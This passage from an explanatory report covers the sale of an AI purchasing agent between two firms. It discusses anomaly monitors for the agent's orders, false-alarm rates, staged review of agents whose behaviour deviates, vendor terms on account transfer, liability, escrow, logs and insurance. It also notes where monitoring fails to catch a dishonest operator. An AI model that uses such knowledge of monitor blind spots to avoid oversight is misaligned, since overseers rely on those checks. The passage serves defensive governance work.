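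The orders themselves are harder to fake, because the operator can profit only by changing them. The payment provider could track the average order, the share of spending that goes to new suppliers and the number of new delivery addresses. The behavioural profile in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* also includes average trade size. These figures can change for innocent reasons, such as an office move.

False alarms are the main difficulty. If p is the share of orders that are bad, d the share of bad orders that the monitor detects and f the share of good orders that it wrongly flags, then:

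```
share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders over 50 days, and 1% of them are bad. If the monitor catches 80% of the bad orders but also flags 10% of the good ones, it will catch eight of the ten bad orders and raise 99 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alerts will be real. A stricter threshold for raising alerts might catch five bad orders and raise ten false alarms.

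*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how test results can overstate the reliability of a failure detector's alerts. In one set of tests, 97% to 99% of the detector's alerts were correct, but 87% of the runs were failures. According to the paper, most alerts would be false at realistic failure rates.

The payment provider can respond in stages instead of stopping the agent at every alert. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), an agent that slightly exceeds the threshold comes under review, while one that exceeds it by more than half has to pass a full check before it can return to work. In a simulation, every agent with deliberately altered behaviour triggered the full check. The result depended on careful calibration, because comparing samples of different sizes had produced false alarms about 90% of the time. For the purchasing agent, a small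 deviation could lower the limit to $100 per order until a person has reviewed the deviation, and a large one could pause the agent.

### What the contracts should cover

The sale contract binds only firms A and B, so the customers' contracts need their own terms on a change of operator. The contract with the agent's model vendor probably has such terms already.

#### Model vendors' terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar a customer from assigning its rights without written consent, and any attempt to assign them without it is void. They also bar the customer from reselling the service without approval. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity. Even if Anthropic consents to an assignment, the original customer keeps its obligations. Firm A would therefore do better to stop using its account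 for the agent and let firm B open its own.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement prohibits customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys and from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. A customer can assign the agreement only to a company that takes over substantially all of its business or assets, and must give at least 30 days' notice. Firm A is selling one agent, so its sale would not qualify. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer version that took effect on 1 January 2026, so a seller should check the current wording.

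An honest buyer who reads these terms will open a new account, which also gives the agent a new API key. The vendor may not notice if a dishonest buyer keeps using firm A's account. In that case the terms help mainly afterwards, because the vendor can suspend the account and hold firm A responsible for its use.

A ban on assignment usually does not cover the sale of a company's shares, so firm A's customers need a separate change-of-control clause if they want to know about such a sale. The clause could require 30 days' notice and let each customer withdraw before the change takes effect.

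#### Dividing liability at the recorded time

The simplest rule is that firm A is responsible for orders sent before 09:00 and firm B for orders sent afterwards. The contract has to specify which event determines responsibility. If it is the time of sending, an order the agent sent at 08:57 on the previous Friday is firm A's, even if the supplier shipped it on Tuesday. Firm A should also be responsible for the order with the unknown outcome, unless firm B sends it again without checking whether the first attempt succeeded.

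An order signed with the old key after 09:00 needs a separate rule. If firm A kept a copy of the key or failed to cancel the payment token, firm A should pay. If a supplier had received notice and accepted the old key anyway, the supplier's contract should make it bear the loss. The recorded handover time settles only what firms A and B owe each other, so a supplier that never heard of the sale may still be able to claim from firm A.

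#### Copies, money and logs

Firm A should promise that it has kept no keys and no copy of the agent, apart from the logs and any records the law requires. Firm B can partly check this by asking suppliers and the payment provider to report any attempt to use the old key, since an attempt after 09:00 shows that somebody still has it. A secret copy of the memory is much harder to detect, because firm A could use it to win back customers without signing anything with the old key.

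Holding back part of the price gives firm A a reason to keep its promise. If the price is $60,000, firm B could pay $12,000 to a neutral third party, who would release it to firm A after 120 days. This would cover one day's misuse of a forgotten token, but not the $900,000 that a 90-day token could expose, so holding back money does not replace revoking tokens. Firm A may also want a deposit from firm B, because customers whose orders go wrong will probably complain first to firm A, the firm they know.

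Both firms also need the right to see each other's logs. Firm B has to answer customers' questions about old orders, and firm A may need the new logs to show that it did not send a disputed order. The contract should say how long each firm keeps its logs, how quickly it must produce them and which customer details it removes first.

| Clause | With an honest buyer | With a dishonest buyer |
|---|---|---|
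| Notice and consent before a change of control | Customers can check the buyer and choose whether to stay | The buyer ignores it, but customers can end the contract and claim damages if they find out |
| Ban on assigning or reselling accounts | The buyer opens its own account | The vendor can suspend the account, and the seller answers for its use |
| Liability divided at a recorded time | Settles most disputes between the two firms | Helps the seller only if the logs are reliable and the buyer can pay |
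| Access to logs | Both firms can answer complaints | The buyer may delete or alter its own, so other companies' records are more useful |
| Deposit from the buyer | Ties up money that the buyer will get back | Pays claims even if the buyer disappears |
| Right for customers and the payment provider to stop the agent at once | The buyer rarely sees it used | Limits the loss without waiting for a court |

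The deposit and the right to stop the agent are the strongest protections against a dishonest buyer, because they work without the buyer's cooperation after the sale. If the buyer hides the sale, there is no deposit, but the payment provider can still stop the agent.

Spending limits should be the same in the contract and in the software. *Ricardian-TEA* (Sgantzos and Ferrara, 2026) proposes linking the two so that one figure sets both limits. Under this proposal, the agent, the other party and a shared ledger each sign a receipt for every transaction. If the contract text changes, the agent needs a new identity, because the old one contains a hash of the original text.

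The limits can easily diverge, as they do in the paper's own examples, where the limit is $100 in the explanation but 100 ether in the code. Outside a test network, 100 ether is worth far more than $100. The prototype ran only on test networks. The method also does not detect an operator who buys the key and leaves the contract unchanged.

#### Insurance

Insurance can pay for losses that neither firm can afford, but there is little public evidence about how insurers treat agents that change hands. Erik P, who responded as an individual to a Financial Stability Board consultation, says insurers in fields such as aviation already require documented configurations, controls they can verify and a way to attribute actions. Erik P suggests that similar records could help insurers cover AI agents, but is arguing for a particular scheme and doesn't provide evidence of what policies for agents contain.

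Firm A needs insurance that covers complaints made after the sale about earlier orders, and firm B needs its own policy to start no later than 09:00. Both should tell their insurers about the handover in writing. If firm B secretly ran the agent under firm A's name, firm A's insurer might refuse to pay claims over firm B's orders, and firm B might have no policy that covered them. Customers who depend on the agent could ask for proof of insurance that names the current operator, and ask again at each renewal.
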